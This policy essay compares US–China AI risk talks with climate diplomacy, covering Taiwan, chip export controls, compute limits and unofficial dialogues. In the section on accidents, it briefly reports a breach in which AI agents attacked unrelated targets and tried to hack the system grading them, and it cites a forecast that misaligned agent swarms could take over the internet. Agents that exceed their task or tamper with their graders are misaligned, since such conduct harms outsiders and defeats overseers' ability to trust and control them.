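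The climate envoys, John Kerry and Xie Zhenhua, stayed in touch during the break. But Kerry said they talked without agendas, notes or decisions and needed a signal from their presidents to do more (Climate Home News, *Biden and Xi unshackle Cop27 climate teams to formalise talks*). The signal came on 14 November, 101 days after the suspension, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Bali. According to the White House readout (2022), they agreed to "empower key senior officials" to keep communicating on climate change and other subjects.

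China never announced that the suspension was over. On 15 November it had still not resumed climate talks outside COP27, the UN conference then under way in Egypt, according to S&P Global's *US, China agree to facilitate COP27 success, but differences remain* (2022). When a reporter asked Kerry later that week whether formal talks had resumed, he said, "Yes, we are talking" (KTVZ).

The suspension probably did little direct harm to the climate. Byford Tsang, an analyst quoted by Climate Home News, pointed out that the two countries' working group had produced no concrete results before then. Greenhouse gases also build up over decades, so negotiators can often make up for a few lost months.

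Even three months without contact would be a long time in an AI emergency, and the military channels stayed closed for 15 months, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023). The AI incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 is more like those military channels than like climate talks, because it is meant for emergencies. The two armed forces might need it most in a confrontation around Taiwan, which is when China cut the military channels in 2022.

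The same 2023 readout records the two leaders' first agreement to hold government talks on AI. Those talks therefore began as part of repairing a relationship that a dispute over Taiwan had damaged.

### Wang Yi's oasis and the arms-control talks

China had warned that climate talks would not be exempt from other disputes. In July 2021, Kerry's adviser Jonathan Pershing told American lawmakers that climate change and human rights were things "we can separate out", according to CNN (2021). Wang Yi, then China's foreign minister, rejected that approach when he spoke to Kerry that September. He said the United States wanted climate cooperation to be an oasis, but if deserts surrounded it, "sooner or later, the 'oasis' will be desertified" (China Daily (2021)). Pelosi visited Taiwan eleven months later. Hong Kong Free Press (2023) reported that Wang told Kerry much the same in July 2023, after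 the talks had resumed.

Beijing has also applied this principle to nuclear weapons. American and Chinese officials met for arms-control talks in November 2023, and Washington proposed another round. On 17 July 2024 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China would "hold off" because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan. The State Department replied that the decision "undermines strategic stability" and makes an arms race more likely (Liang 2024, *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*).

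The arms sales were modest, since the four government-run packages that Liang lists between the meeting and the suspension total about $1 billion. China was also reluctant to discuss its nuclear forces because its arsenal is much smaller than the American one, so Taiwan may have been partly an excuse. Four months after the suspension, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China's leaders can evidently refuse detailed talks between officials and still agree to a short statement of principle.

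Washington has also linked Taiwan to cooperation with Beijing. The German Marshall Fund's *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan* counts three earlier pauses in major arms sales to Taiwan since 2005, and says that American governments often delayed sales for fear of undermining cooperation with Beijing. One pause lasted from 2011 to 2015, and the joint climate announcement came during it, in 2014. Because the most successful years of US–China climate diplomacy were also years with few major arms sales, they are weak evidence that such talks can survive a serious quarrel over Taiwan. The timing does not prove that Barack Obama held back weapons for the sake of the climate.

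### Taiwan's share of advanced chips

The United States and China house about 90% of the world's frontier computing power, according to *The Economist*'s *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma*, but neither country makes most of the chips that provide this power. Nvidia, an American company, designs the most widely used AI chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures them.

Taiwan had 69% of the world's capacity for making the most advanced processors (those below 10 nanometres) in 2022, according to a 2024 estimate by the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group. South Korea had nearly all the rest. The two organisations expected Taiwan's share to fall to 47% by 2032 and the American share to rise from almost nothing to 28%. Taiwan's share for AI chips alone is probably higher, because South Korean factories make few of them. In September 2026 *Arms, chips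 and communiqués* still described the island as the producer of most advanced chips.

Production is slowly moving to the United States. TSMC's first factory in Arizona began making advanced chips in late 2024, and in 2025 the company raised its planned investment there to $165 billion. It expects Arizona to have about 30% of its capacity for the newest generations of chips once all the planned factories are running. Nvidia celebrated its first Arizona-made wafer of Blackwell AI chips in October 2025, but the wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins processors to memory.

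The AI chip supply chain also has bottlenecks outside Taiwan. South Korean companies make most of the specialised memory for AI chips, and a single Dutch company makes the machines that print the finest circuits. But Taiwan is the only one of these three places that China claims as its territory and the United States helps to arm.

Taiwan emits less than 1% of the world's greenhouse gases and is not a party to the Paris Agreement. Climate negotiators can leave it out with little effect on the climate, but a system for tracking AI chips that left out Taiwan would miss most of them at the point where they are easiest to count.

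### The Geneva meeting and the demand for chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The rules cover chips made in Taiwan because American companies design most of them and the factories depend on American technology. Washington therefore has a large say in who may buy Taiwan's most valuable product.

Chinese officials raised this at the Geneva meeting in May 2024, where, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, the discussion drifted into politics and trade. An *Economist* article of 9 May 2026 ("MAD problem") claims that Beijing refused to discuss AI safety until Washington lifted the controls.

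The article cites anonymous sources without saying which side they were on. After the meeting, China publicly complained about American restrictions on its AI industry. This supports part of the story, but it does not show that lifting the restrictions was a precondition for any discussion of safety.

Beijing may have had reasons besides wanting the chips. Tong Zhao, an expert on nuclear arms control at the Carnegie Endowment, told *The Economist* that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior partner. They worry that such deals would slow China's development or lock it into second place, and remember the "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed in the nineteenth century. Officials who think this way would see a limit on AI as fair only after China had a chance to catch up.

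MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep export controls out of the AI dialogue. They also oppose offering China more powerful chips in exchange for restraint on openly released models. They cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants much tighter controls but agrees that the dialogue should not cover them. This separation is easier for Americans to favour because it leaves the controls in place, while China would have to talk about safety and set aside its main complaint.

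### H200 sales and the restrictions of November 2026

Events in 2026 complicate the idea that Beijing mainly wants American chips. After meeting Xi in 2025, Trump said he would allow approved Chinese customers to buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip for training and running AI models. In January 2026 his administration began reviewing applications individually. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the export controls office, later pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

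Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 chips each. But Chinese customs blocked deliveries, and by July a US trade official said very few chips had arrived (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Beijing wanted to reduce its dependence on American technology, even though Chinese companies were short of computing power.

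A trade developed in the autumn. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story. Several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s. Roughly 600,000 more were stored in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

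The H200 does about as many calculations a second as Nvidia's older H100, so in 90 days the chips in Hong Kong could complete almost 19 training runs of 10²⁶ operations each. A company with 10,000 of these chips would need more than nine months to complete one.

On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted exports to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies based in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule is aimed at Chinese companies that rent advanced chips abroad instead of buying them, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026). The administration was divided over how to regulate such sales. The rule followed a controversy over Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that US officials began investigating in 2024 as part of an inquiry into companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China (*US Tightens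 Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026)).

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China and had no current plans to ship more. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, said more generally that national security was changing the company's market, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Either American politics or Beijing's import limits could explain the decision.

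These events make chips look less useful as a bargaining tool than they did after Geneva. A government that leaves 600,000 licensed chips in a warehouse is unlikely to make large concessions on AI safety to get more like them. It might still make them for newer chips or chipmaking equipment, but Washington has much stronger reasons to refuse those.

### Could inspectors count chips in Taiwan?

Brundage and Werner expect any US–China agreement on AI to rely on tracking computing power. Tracking it through a chip registry would mean starting in Taiwan's factories.

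Taiwan's status would complicate a chip registry. Someone on the island would have to collect the records and let inspectors in, and Beijing would object to any text that treated Taiwan's government as a party. Taiwan might also refuse to carry out an agreement that the United States and China had negotiated without it. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected Taiwan's nuclear facilities for decades, although Taiwan is not a member, and a similar arrangement for chips could partly solve the problem. Alternatively, the two governments could make the American companies that design the chips responsible for the records.

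The chips already in China are a bigger problem. Some were smuggled in, in breach of US export controls, so owners who registered them would be admitting to illegal purchases. Washington might have to promise not to act on what it learned, which would be hard to defend in Congress. A registry in Taiwan would also miss chips made in mainland China, so it would cover most American computing power but only part of China's unless inspectors could also visit Chinese factories.

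### What would a war do to AI development?

A war over Taiwan would cut off the supply of chips that both countries' AI plans depend on. In the worst of five scenarios that Bloomberg Economics modelled in February 2026, a US–China war over the island would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of its economic output. *Arms, chips and communiqués* reports that such a war could severely reduce access to chips for AI data centres, cars, planes and phones.

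A war over Taiwan would slow AI development but not stop it. Data centres outside the fighting would still have their chips, and developers would keep finding better ways to use them. If the computing needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, then in a year the same chips could do work that would take about 2.8 times as many today. War would also be a very poor way to slow AI down for safety, because it would probably end the AI dialogue and would give both armed forces strong reasons to use systems that nobody had tested properly.

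If Taiwan's chip factories shut down, American AI developers might lose more than Chinese ones, because they buy most of TSMC's best AI chips and China is already cut off from many of them. By making China's AI industry less dependent on Taiwan, export controls have the unwanted side effect of weakening one of China's reasons to avoid a war. But China has many other reasons, including its trade, its imports of ordinary Taiwanese chips and the danger of fighting a nuclear power.

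AI could also make a war more likely. Brundage and Werner warn that if Chinese leaders came to see American AI as a threat to their rule, they might speed up plans to invade Taiwan or attack weak points in the chip supply. The two writers did not think Beijing saw AI this way in April 2025. A credible agreement on AI could reduce this danger, since China would have less reason to attack the source of an American lead if it did not expect the lead to be decisive.

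No climate policy creates a similar temptation. If the United States gained a large lead in cheap solar power, China could not end that lead by blockading Taiwan, and it would have little reason to try.

### How a limit on compute could affect Taiwan's security

An agreement that limited computing power would change what the island's factories are worth to each side. Suppose that China expects an American lead in AI to cost it V, and that cutting off Taiwan's chips would remove a share d of that lead. Suppose also that a blockade would cost China K, including the risk of war. If Chinese leaders cared only about AI, a blockade would pay when d × V is greater than K. The numbers in this table are invented:

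| Situation | Gain (d × V) | Cost (K) | Does a blockade pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement, and most chips come from Taiwan | 0.7 × 100 = 70 | 60 | Yes |
| A limit on compute makes the American lead smaller | 0.7 × 60 = 42 | 60 | No |
| Half of Taiwan's production moves to the United States | 0.35 × 100 = 35 | 60 | No |
| Half moves, and Washington is less willing to defend Taiwan | 0.35 × 100 = 35 | 30 | Yes |

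The last row describes a common fear in Taiwan. Many people there call the chip industry a "silicon shield" because the world's need for the chips gives other countries a reason to protect the island. A limit on compute could also weaken that shield if it made the chips less important to the United States, so Taiwan's government would have reason to worry even about an agreement that made everyone safer from AI.

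The effect is easy to exaggerate. A limit on the largest training runs would not end the demand for chips, since companies also need them to run models for customers, and TSMC makes chips for phones and many other products. The dispute is also older than TSMC, which was founded decades after Beijing first claimed the island. When Ely Ratner, then a senior Pentagon official, explained to senators in 2021 why Taiwan mattered, he stressed its position among American allies, its place on major trade routes and its democracy. *Arms, chips and communiqués* quotes these reasons, all of which would still apply after an agreement on AI.

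### Did AI talks in 2026 escape the Taiwan dispute?

AI talks went ahead in 2026 even though the two countries disagreed about Taiwan and chips. In December 2025, Washington approved a record $11.1 billion arms sale to Taiwan. China condemned the sale and held a two-day military exercise near the island (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), but Xi still received Trump in May and agreed to an AI dialogue. The sale was about eleven times as large as the ones Liang lists before the 2024 suspension, so the size of a sale alone does not determine how China reacts.

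Chip controls did not stop the talks either. The US trade representative said the controls had not come up at the May summit, according to Stan. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days after the new restrictions of 16 November, despite what CBS News' *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China* called a "widening scandal" over American chips reaching China. If Beijing did insist in 2024 that chip controls end before it would discuss AI safety, it seems to have dropped that condition, at least for a general conversation.

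But Washington avoided the step most likely to anger Beijing, which was to move ahead with a second arms package for Taiwan, worth about $14 billion. The package includes Patriot missiles, a radar and a command system for Taiwan's planned air defences, according to eNCA's *What's holding up Washington's $14bn arms sale to Taiwan?* (2026), an AFP story. Congress informally cleared it in January. As of 9 November, the White House had not sent Congress the formal notification that a sale requires, the German Marshall Fund reports.

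The administration says it needs the weapons for its war with Iran. Trump has also called the Taiwan arms sale a "very good negotiating chip" with China, which is another reason to doubt that it will happen soon. The South China Morning Post reports that Beijing asked Washington for smaller packages and slower approvals, and for none at all around the May summit. In September, Beijing reportedly threatened to cancel the Washington summit if the sale went through. Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026) reports that analysts then expected a further delay because the two leaders were due to meet twice more in 2026.

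If the September threat was real, it was a case of outside linkage, even though China suspended nothing. The summit that settled the terms of the AI dialogue took place while the arms sale was on hold. Taiwan's representative in Washington noted that neither government's list of results mentioned the island (Prokerala's *Taiwan presses Trump on $14 billion arms deal* (2026)), and Trump said that he and Xi "didn't spend a lot of time" on it (Open Magazine's *Trump-Xi Summit*). This is weak evidence that Taiwan no longer matters, because the delay in the sale gave Beijing less to complain about.

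The AI dialogue will be at greater risk if Trump approves the package. The German Marshall Fund expects Beijing to be angrier the longer the hold lasts, and recommends that the administration start with a small part of the sale. An American official has said that the sale is now more likely to be split. Taiwan's defence minister says American arms sales are unchanged, according to ABC News' *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026). If China does retaliate, it could easily suspend the dialogue, since it would lose little while the two sides are only exchanging views.

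### Chinese chipmaking

China is trying to make its own AI chips, which could make AI less dependent on Taiwan. The Chinese telecoms company Huawei designs the chips, and the manufacturer SMIC produces them with older equipment because export controls keep it from buying the best machines. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong are triple that number, and each is more powerful than Huawei's 2025 chips. Some of Huawei's own supply also came from Taiwan. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million processor dies from TSMC through intermediaries.

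Chinese output has probably grown since then, and Beijing's import limits guarantee local manufacturers more customers. If those manufacturers caught up, American export controls would be much less effective, and the two governments would have less to argue about on chips. China would also gain less from blocking American access to Taiwan's factories if enough production had moved to Arizona.

However, an agreement would become harder to check. Inspectors can now learn a great deal from TSMC's sales, but they would then have to count chips inside Chinese factories, where Beijing has the most control over what they see. A treaty that relies on tracking chips may be easiest to start while both countries still depend on Taiwan.

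## What could make AI risk talks easier than climate talks?

The United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power but produce less than half of its carbon dioxide, so they could settle more between themselves on AI than on climate. An AI accident might also hurt the country that caused it within months, which gives each government a selfish reason to take some precautions. But these advantages mostly help with modest steps, such as exchanging testing methods, and much less with an agreement that would limit a country's best models.

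### Two countries instead of nearly 200

| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, 2026 | 13% | 32% | 55% |
| AI computing power acquired since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | About 18% |

The emissions shares come from *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The computing shares come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which estimates them from customs records and includes the chips that China makes itself.

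Climate negotiators need many more governments to reach the same coverage. The seven largest emitters of carbon dioxide produced only about 64% of the total in 2024, and countries that each emitted less than 2% produced about a third, according to The Guardian's *Small-emitting nations account for 32% of global emissions* (2026). The two countries' lead in frontier models is even larger. In a chart by the commentator Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models, the United States and China account for nearly all the computing used to train those models. A bargain between two governments also cannot collapse, as the main text at Antalya did, because a third government objects.

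However, the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, while China emits about two and a half times as much carbon dioxide as the United States. A cap at the same level for both countries would constrain American companies first, while an equal percentage cut would preserve the American lead. Negotiators might therefore argue about baselines as much as climate negotiators have.

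Downloadable models are a bigger problem, because Chinese developers release nearly all their models for download. Before the Beijing summit, McGuire estimated in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China was eight months behind the United States. Xiao reported that by September the Chinese model Kimi K3 had shocked Silicon Valley by coming so close to the best American models. A dangerous ability that first appears in a closed American model could therefore be available to download within a year, and preventing misuse would then depend on the least careful user.

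The computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance is also falling. If it keeps halving every eight months, a developer with a tenth of a leading company's computing power could match today's best model in a little over two years. The small number of parties is therefore a temporary advantage, but it is still useful because only a few companies publish the strongest downloadable models, and governments could require those companies to test a model before release.

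Two governments can also be hard to organise. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that neither government has yet combined the ability to test models with authority over national security. Xiao describes a similar gap between the companies and universities that know most about the risks and the governments that make the policy.

### Accidents that hurt the developer

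A power company that burns coal suffers almost none of the climate damage it causes. An AI company that loses control of a model could lose its own data, its customers and its permission to operate, and its government would face damage at home. The AI company and its government therefore have a reason to take precautions even if no other country does.

Suppose that delaying a model for more testing lowers the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. With invented figures for the damage, the delay is worth different amounts to different parties:

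| Whose losses count | Damage from an accident | Expected benefit of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's | $50 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Its whole country's | $400 billion | $4 billion |
| The whole world's | $1,000 billion | $10 billion |

If the delay costs $1 billion, the developer will skip it, but its government has a reason to require it whatever the rival does. If the delay costs $6 billion, the government won't require it either, even though the world as a whole would gain from it. Only an agreement could then make the delay worthwhile for each country.

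China has regulated AI without waiting for such an agreement. Over the past four years it has made registration and testing of models compulsory, and Sheehan writes that this did not dramatically slow innovation. But the early rules mainly protected the state's control of information, so they are good evidence that Beijing will regulate AI for its own reasons but weaker evidence that it already guards against losing control of a model.

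The Hugging Face breach showed the limits of self-interest as a reason for developers to prevent accidents. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. The attack did little economic damage, and some of it fell on a company that had not built the agents. A developer has less reason to prevent accidents that mostly harm outsiders, and even less reason to worry about strangers misusing a model it has published.

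### Old emissions and new chips

Much of the argument at climate conferences is about past emissions. The United States has produced about a quarter of all the carbon dioxide ever released from fossil fuels, and China about 15%. CSIRO estimates that the world's remaining carbon budget for an even chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C is 150 billion tonnes, less than four years of emissions at the current rate. Developing countries argue that rich countries used up most of the budget and should pay for the consequences.

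Rich countries promised in 2009 to provide $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, but did not reach that level until 2022. In 2024 they agreed to lead in raising $300 billion a year by 2035. American officials have long wanted China to pay as well, but the 1992 climate convention treats it as a developing country with no duty to contribute.

AI talks do not have to settle who owes what for past activity, as climate talks do for past emissions. Neither government is asking the other to pay for past research. Training a model in 2020 did not use up a shared allowance, as emitting carbon did, and the greatest danger comes from models that nobody has built yet.

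But China could ask for chips or models instead of money. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory. A freeze at present levels would leave China far behind, so Beijing could reasonably ask for something in return.

In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection by members of an unofficial US–China dialogue, Qi Haotian of the Chinese delegation argues that rules on AI should leave room for development. Qi warns that broad restrictions could widen technology gaps between countries. A dispute over access to advanced chips could be harder to settle than one over climate finance, despite its shorter history, because the chips could strengthen a rival.

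### Harm within a leader's time in office

A president who cuts emissions will see almost none of the benefit to the climate while in office. The United States emits about 5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels a year, so stopping completely for a four-year term would avoid about 20 billion tonnes. At 0.45°C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes, the world would be less than a hundredth of a degree cooler than it would otherwise have been.

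An AI disaster could come much sooner than a climate disaster. In September 2026 Amodei feared that a more capable swarm of misaligned agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Trump's term runs until January 2029, and Xi faces no limit on his terms as president. If Amodei is right, both leaders could have to deal with the consequences themselves.

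Experts disagree about how quickly AI will advance, and many expect gradual progress. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026), Biden's former national security adviser, notes that some see AI as a normal technology that countries will take decades to adopt fully, while others expect superintelligence in a few years. He thinks governments should prepare for the whole range. A short timeline would bring the expected rewards closer as well as the risks, so a leader who thinks AI will decide the balance of power before the next election has more reason to be careful, but also more reason to race.

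A frightening event might make governments more willing to negotiate. McGuire argues that American and Soviet nuclear talks produced nothing substantive until the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and that the two countries then agreed on a hotline and a partial nuclear test ban within months. He thinks Chinese leaders have not had a similar experience.

Before the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow had already signed the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which bans nuclear explosions and military bases in Antarctica, and had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958. The crisis probably made their leaders more willing to agree, but they could move quickly because officials had already done much of the work. That is a good reason to start technical talks on AI before a disaster.

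### Terrorists and criminals as a shared concern

Talks about the misuse of AI can start with people whom neither government wants to protect, whereas climate talks require the two governments to negotiate over what their own power stations and factories do.

In the Brookings collection, Kyle Chan proposes shared limits on what models may tell users about cyberattacks and about biological and chemical weapons. Otherwise, a terrorist could use whichever country's models had the weakest safeguards, which Chan calls "safety arbitrage". He also suggests exchanging information about attempted misuse and setting up a hotline, since a criminal group might make its attack look as if the other country had launched it. Xiao suggests voluntary "negative lists" of cyber activities that both sides consider unacceptable.

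McGuire agrees that both countries would suffer if someone used AI to make a biological weapon. But he doubts Beijing considers this the most urgent problem, and thinks Chinese leaders worry more about falling further behind the United States. Michael O'Hanlon, another contributor to the Brookings collection, thinks efforts against misuse will succeed only if the major powers act with a shared purpose instead of using the same technologies against each other.

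A shared fear of criminals has not protected US–China cooperation before. In 2022, China suspended work with the United States on drugs and transnational crime over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The two governments also disagree about who is dangerous, so Washington would be reluctant to share the names or chat records of users whom Beijing considered subversive. Sharing attack methods without identifying the users would avoid much of this difficulty.

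### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

The first steps on AI can require very little of a country, whereas one that promises to cut its emissions has to rebuild much of its energy supply. For example, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also said their countries should carefully consider the risks of military AI and develop it prudently and responsibly.

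The leaders only affirmed a principle, without a treaty, although Werbach calls the result a signed agreement. They did not define human control or provide for any checks. They also left out AI systems that warn of an incoming attack, even though such systems could mislead the person who has to decide how to respond.

Although keeping this promise requires almost no sacrifice, Sullivan says it took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials were sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so agreeing would reveal a difference between Beijing and Moscow.

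MacCarthy and Schonander see the statement as a model for AI talks. They argue that each government already thought it wise to keep humans in control, so neither made its restraint depend on the other's. The two sides negotiated only when and how to say so.

McGuire, by contrast, considers the statement sensible but not a model for agreements that would limit China's AI development. He expects nuclear weapons to remain the only military field in which both countries willingly give up the advantages of AI. According to Scott Bessent's account of the Shenzhen summit, humans would be involved in all military decisions. That would count against McGuire's prediction, but neither government has put such a rule in writing.

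### Parallel action or mutual limits?

Under Sheehan's proposal, "AI safety in parallel", each country would test and regulate its own AI because it considered this necessary for its own security, whatever the other did. The two would also share methods of detecting dangerous abilities and warnings about new threats, through the official dialogue and, on less sensitive subjects, through unofficial talks.

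The exchanges would also show each government what the other was doing. Sheehan argues that without any information, leaders will assume their rival is ignoring safety to win the race. When experts discuss a risk in detail, they can often tell whether their counterparts have thought seriously about it, so his argument does not depend on either side trusting the other's promises.

He rules out bargaining over chips. He thinks a government that works on AI safety only as a half-hearted concession will not do it well, so American officials should leave the talks if chips are all China wants. He would treat binding agreements as a bonus, and he admits his approach might not be enough.

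MacCarthy and Schonander support this approach and at first expected even less from the dialogue. In July 2026, they wrote that no one could reasonably hope for a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines in the dialogue's next phase. Two months later, the governments agreed to set up an incident channel.

Parallel action resembles climate diplomacy under the Paris Agreement, in which each country also chooses its own target and reports on its progress. The approach can work for precautions that benefit a country by more than they cost it, such as the $1 billion delay in the example above. It cannot bring about the $6 billion delay, because each country would be better off leaving that delay to its rival.

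McGuire's argument for mutual limits starts from this weakness. An effective agreement would constrain what both countries may build, but he thinks China will refuse serious limits as long as it believes it can catch up. He considers three ways to change its mind:

- Washington could loosen its export controls and hope that China would then cooperate in good faith. McGuire considers this a gamble with American security.
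- It could wait for a disaster to change Chinese priorities. He rejects this as a gamble on a catastrophe.
- It could tighten export controls and widen the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. This is the course he recommends.

He argues that if the American lead were that large, Beijing would accept limits on its own AI in exchange for even modest limits on American AI. It would keep the agreement for fear that the United States would use its superior models to detect and punish cheating.

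McGuire identifies a real gap in Sheehan's approach, but his own plan has problems too. He says that any agreement reached today would be impossible to verify, but he does not explain how better American models would find a secret training run. A United States two years ahead would also have less reason to limit itself. In the meantime, a larger lead could make Beijing more afraid and push it to cut corners on safety. The plan also needs time, which would be short if Amodei's forecast were even roughly right.

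McGuire's and Sheehan's approaches overlap more than their disagreements suggest. McGuire accepts a dialogue limited to safety, and both want to keep export controls out of it. Washington in effect combined talks with pressure when it tightened its chip rules just before the Shenzhen summit, but the summit produced no published limits on either country's AI.

### Companies that ask for limits

Fossil-fuel companies mostly fought limits on their business. In 1989, oil, coal and car companies and their trade associations formed the Global Climate Coalition, which questioned the science of climate change and campaigned against the Kyoto Protocol. Exxon cast doubt on global warming in public, even though its own scientists had been predicting it fairly accurately since the late 1970s.

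Many people in the AI industry are asking for limits. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI down if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says the number of signatories later passed 1,300. The signatories were particularly concerned about AI that automates the research needed to build better AI, and they wanted countries to coordinate its pace. The institute recommends using the US–China dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid progress and prepare ways to verify them.

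Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into principles for legislation. They include compulsory risk assessments, outside audits and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that by early December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all called for strict limits on the same day.

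David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules in its own favour. For example, a large company can afford expensive audits more easily than a new competitor can. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. Karpf agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

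The charge has some force. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage or the American lead, so it would suit whoever is ahead. But a rule can help a company and also make the public safer. Outside evaluators who can publish unwelcome findings are a disadvantage to Anthropic, and the employees who signed the letter do not set their companies' strategy, though many probably own shares in those companies.

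A company also risks little by calling for a law that seems unlikely to pass. Exxon endorsed a carbon tax in 2009, but in 2021 Greenpeace released a secretly filmed interview in which one of the company's lobbyists called the tax a useful talking point that would never become law. Exxon's chief executive disowned the remarks. It will be easier to judge whether AI companies sincerely support regulation if Congress considers a bill that would delay one of their profitable models.

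Support from American companies may do little to persuade China. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies must lead in AI and praises export controls for protecting their advantage in computing power. Amodei's plan likewise keeps export controls while coordinating with China. Chinese officials could easily see this as the leader asking the runner-up to slow down. DeepSeek's chief executive and a co-founder of Z.ai have spoken publicly about testing and responsible deployment, Xiao reports, but that is much less than asking for limits on their own progress.

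### Do unofficial AI contacts last longer than climate diplomacy?

American and Chinese experts have kept discussing AI when their governments would not. The main channel for security questions is a dialogue that the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing began in October 2019. Diplomats call such meetings of scholars and former officials "Track II".

Yaqi Li's *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026), a runner-up in an essay contest, argues that unofficial AI dialogues have proved sturdier than climate diplomacy. Li counts twelve rounds of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, which continued through the pandemic, the crisis over Taiwan and two changes of American president. Private foundations pay for it, so neither government can end it by cutting a budget. Li argues that climate cooperation depended on presidents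 and their envoys, and shrank when Trump withdrew his support.

The comparison is uneven because it sets private AI talks against official climate diplomacy. Some climate cooperation also survived Trump's first term. The two countries' joint Clean Energy Research Center kept working until 2020, three years after he announced the first withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. In 2019 Jerry Brown, a former governor of California, launched a climate institute at the University of California that works with Tsinghua. The record supports the narrower conclusion that private meetings are harder for governments to stop than official ones, whatever the subject.

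Li also says that cooperation on AI research has intensified. Xiao, whose centre at Tsinghua runs the Chinese side of the Brookings dialogue, gives a more mixed account. In May, Xiao (2026) wrote in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that experts had quietly continued to discuss loss of control, cyberattacks and biological risks. But by September, Xiao was warning that researchers had fewer and fewer chances to meet, and that some feared trouble with future travel if they took part.

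The effect on policy is harder to find. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue's most concrete product is a glossary that explains how each country uses AI terms in national security. The two institutions published it in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026. Li considers it more precise than anything the US government has written on the subject, but says the American agency that sets technical standards has no procedure for using it. The White House's decision to call all AI "super intelligence" suggests the glossary has had little influence there.

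Li's best example of a researcher bringing ideas into government is Jade Leung, who moved from an Oxford research centre to become technology chief of Britain's AI safety institute. Her move is evidence of influence in Britain, but not in the United States or China. Many of the participating Chinese institutions have close ties to the state, so their ideas can reach officials more easily, but foreign colleagues may wonder whether the views they express are their own.

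The incident channel may be an exception. Chan's essay for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue called for an AI hotline, and the governments later agreed to set one up. But the dialogue may have had little influence on that agreement, since the idea of a hotline dates from the Cold War and the Hugging Face breach had given both governments a new reason to want one.

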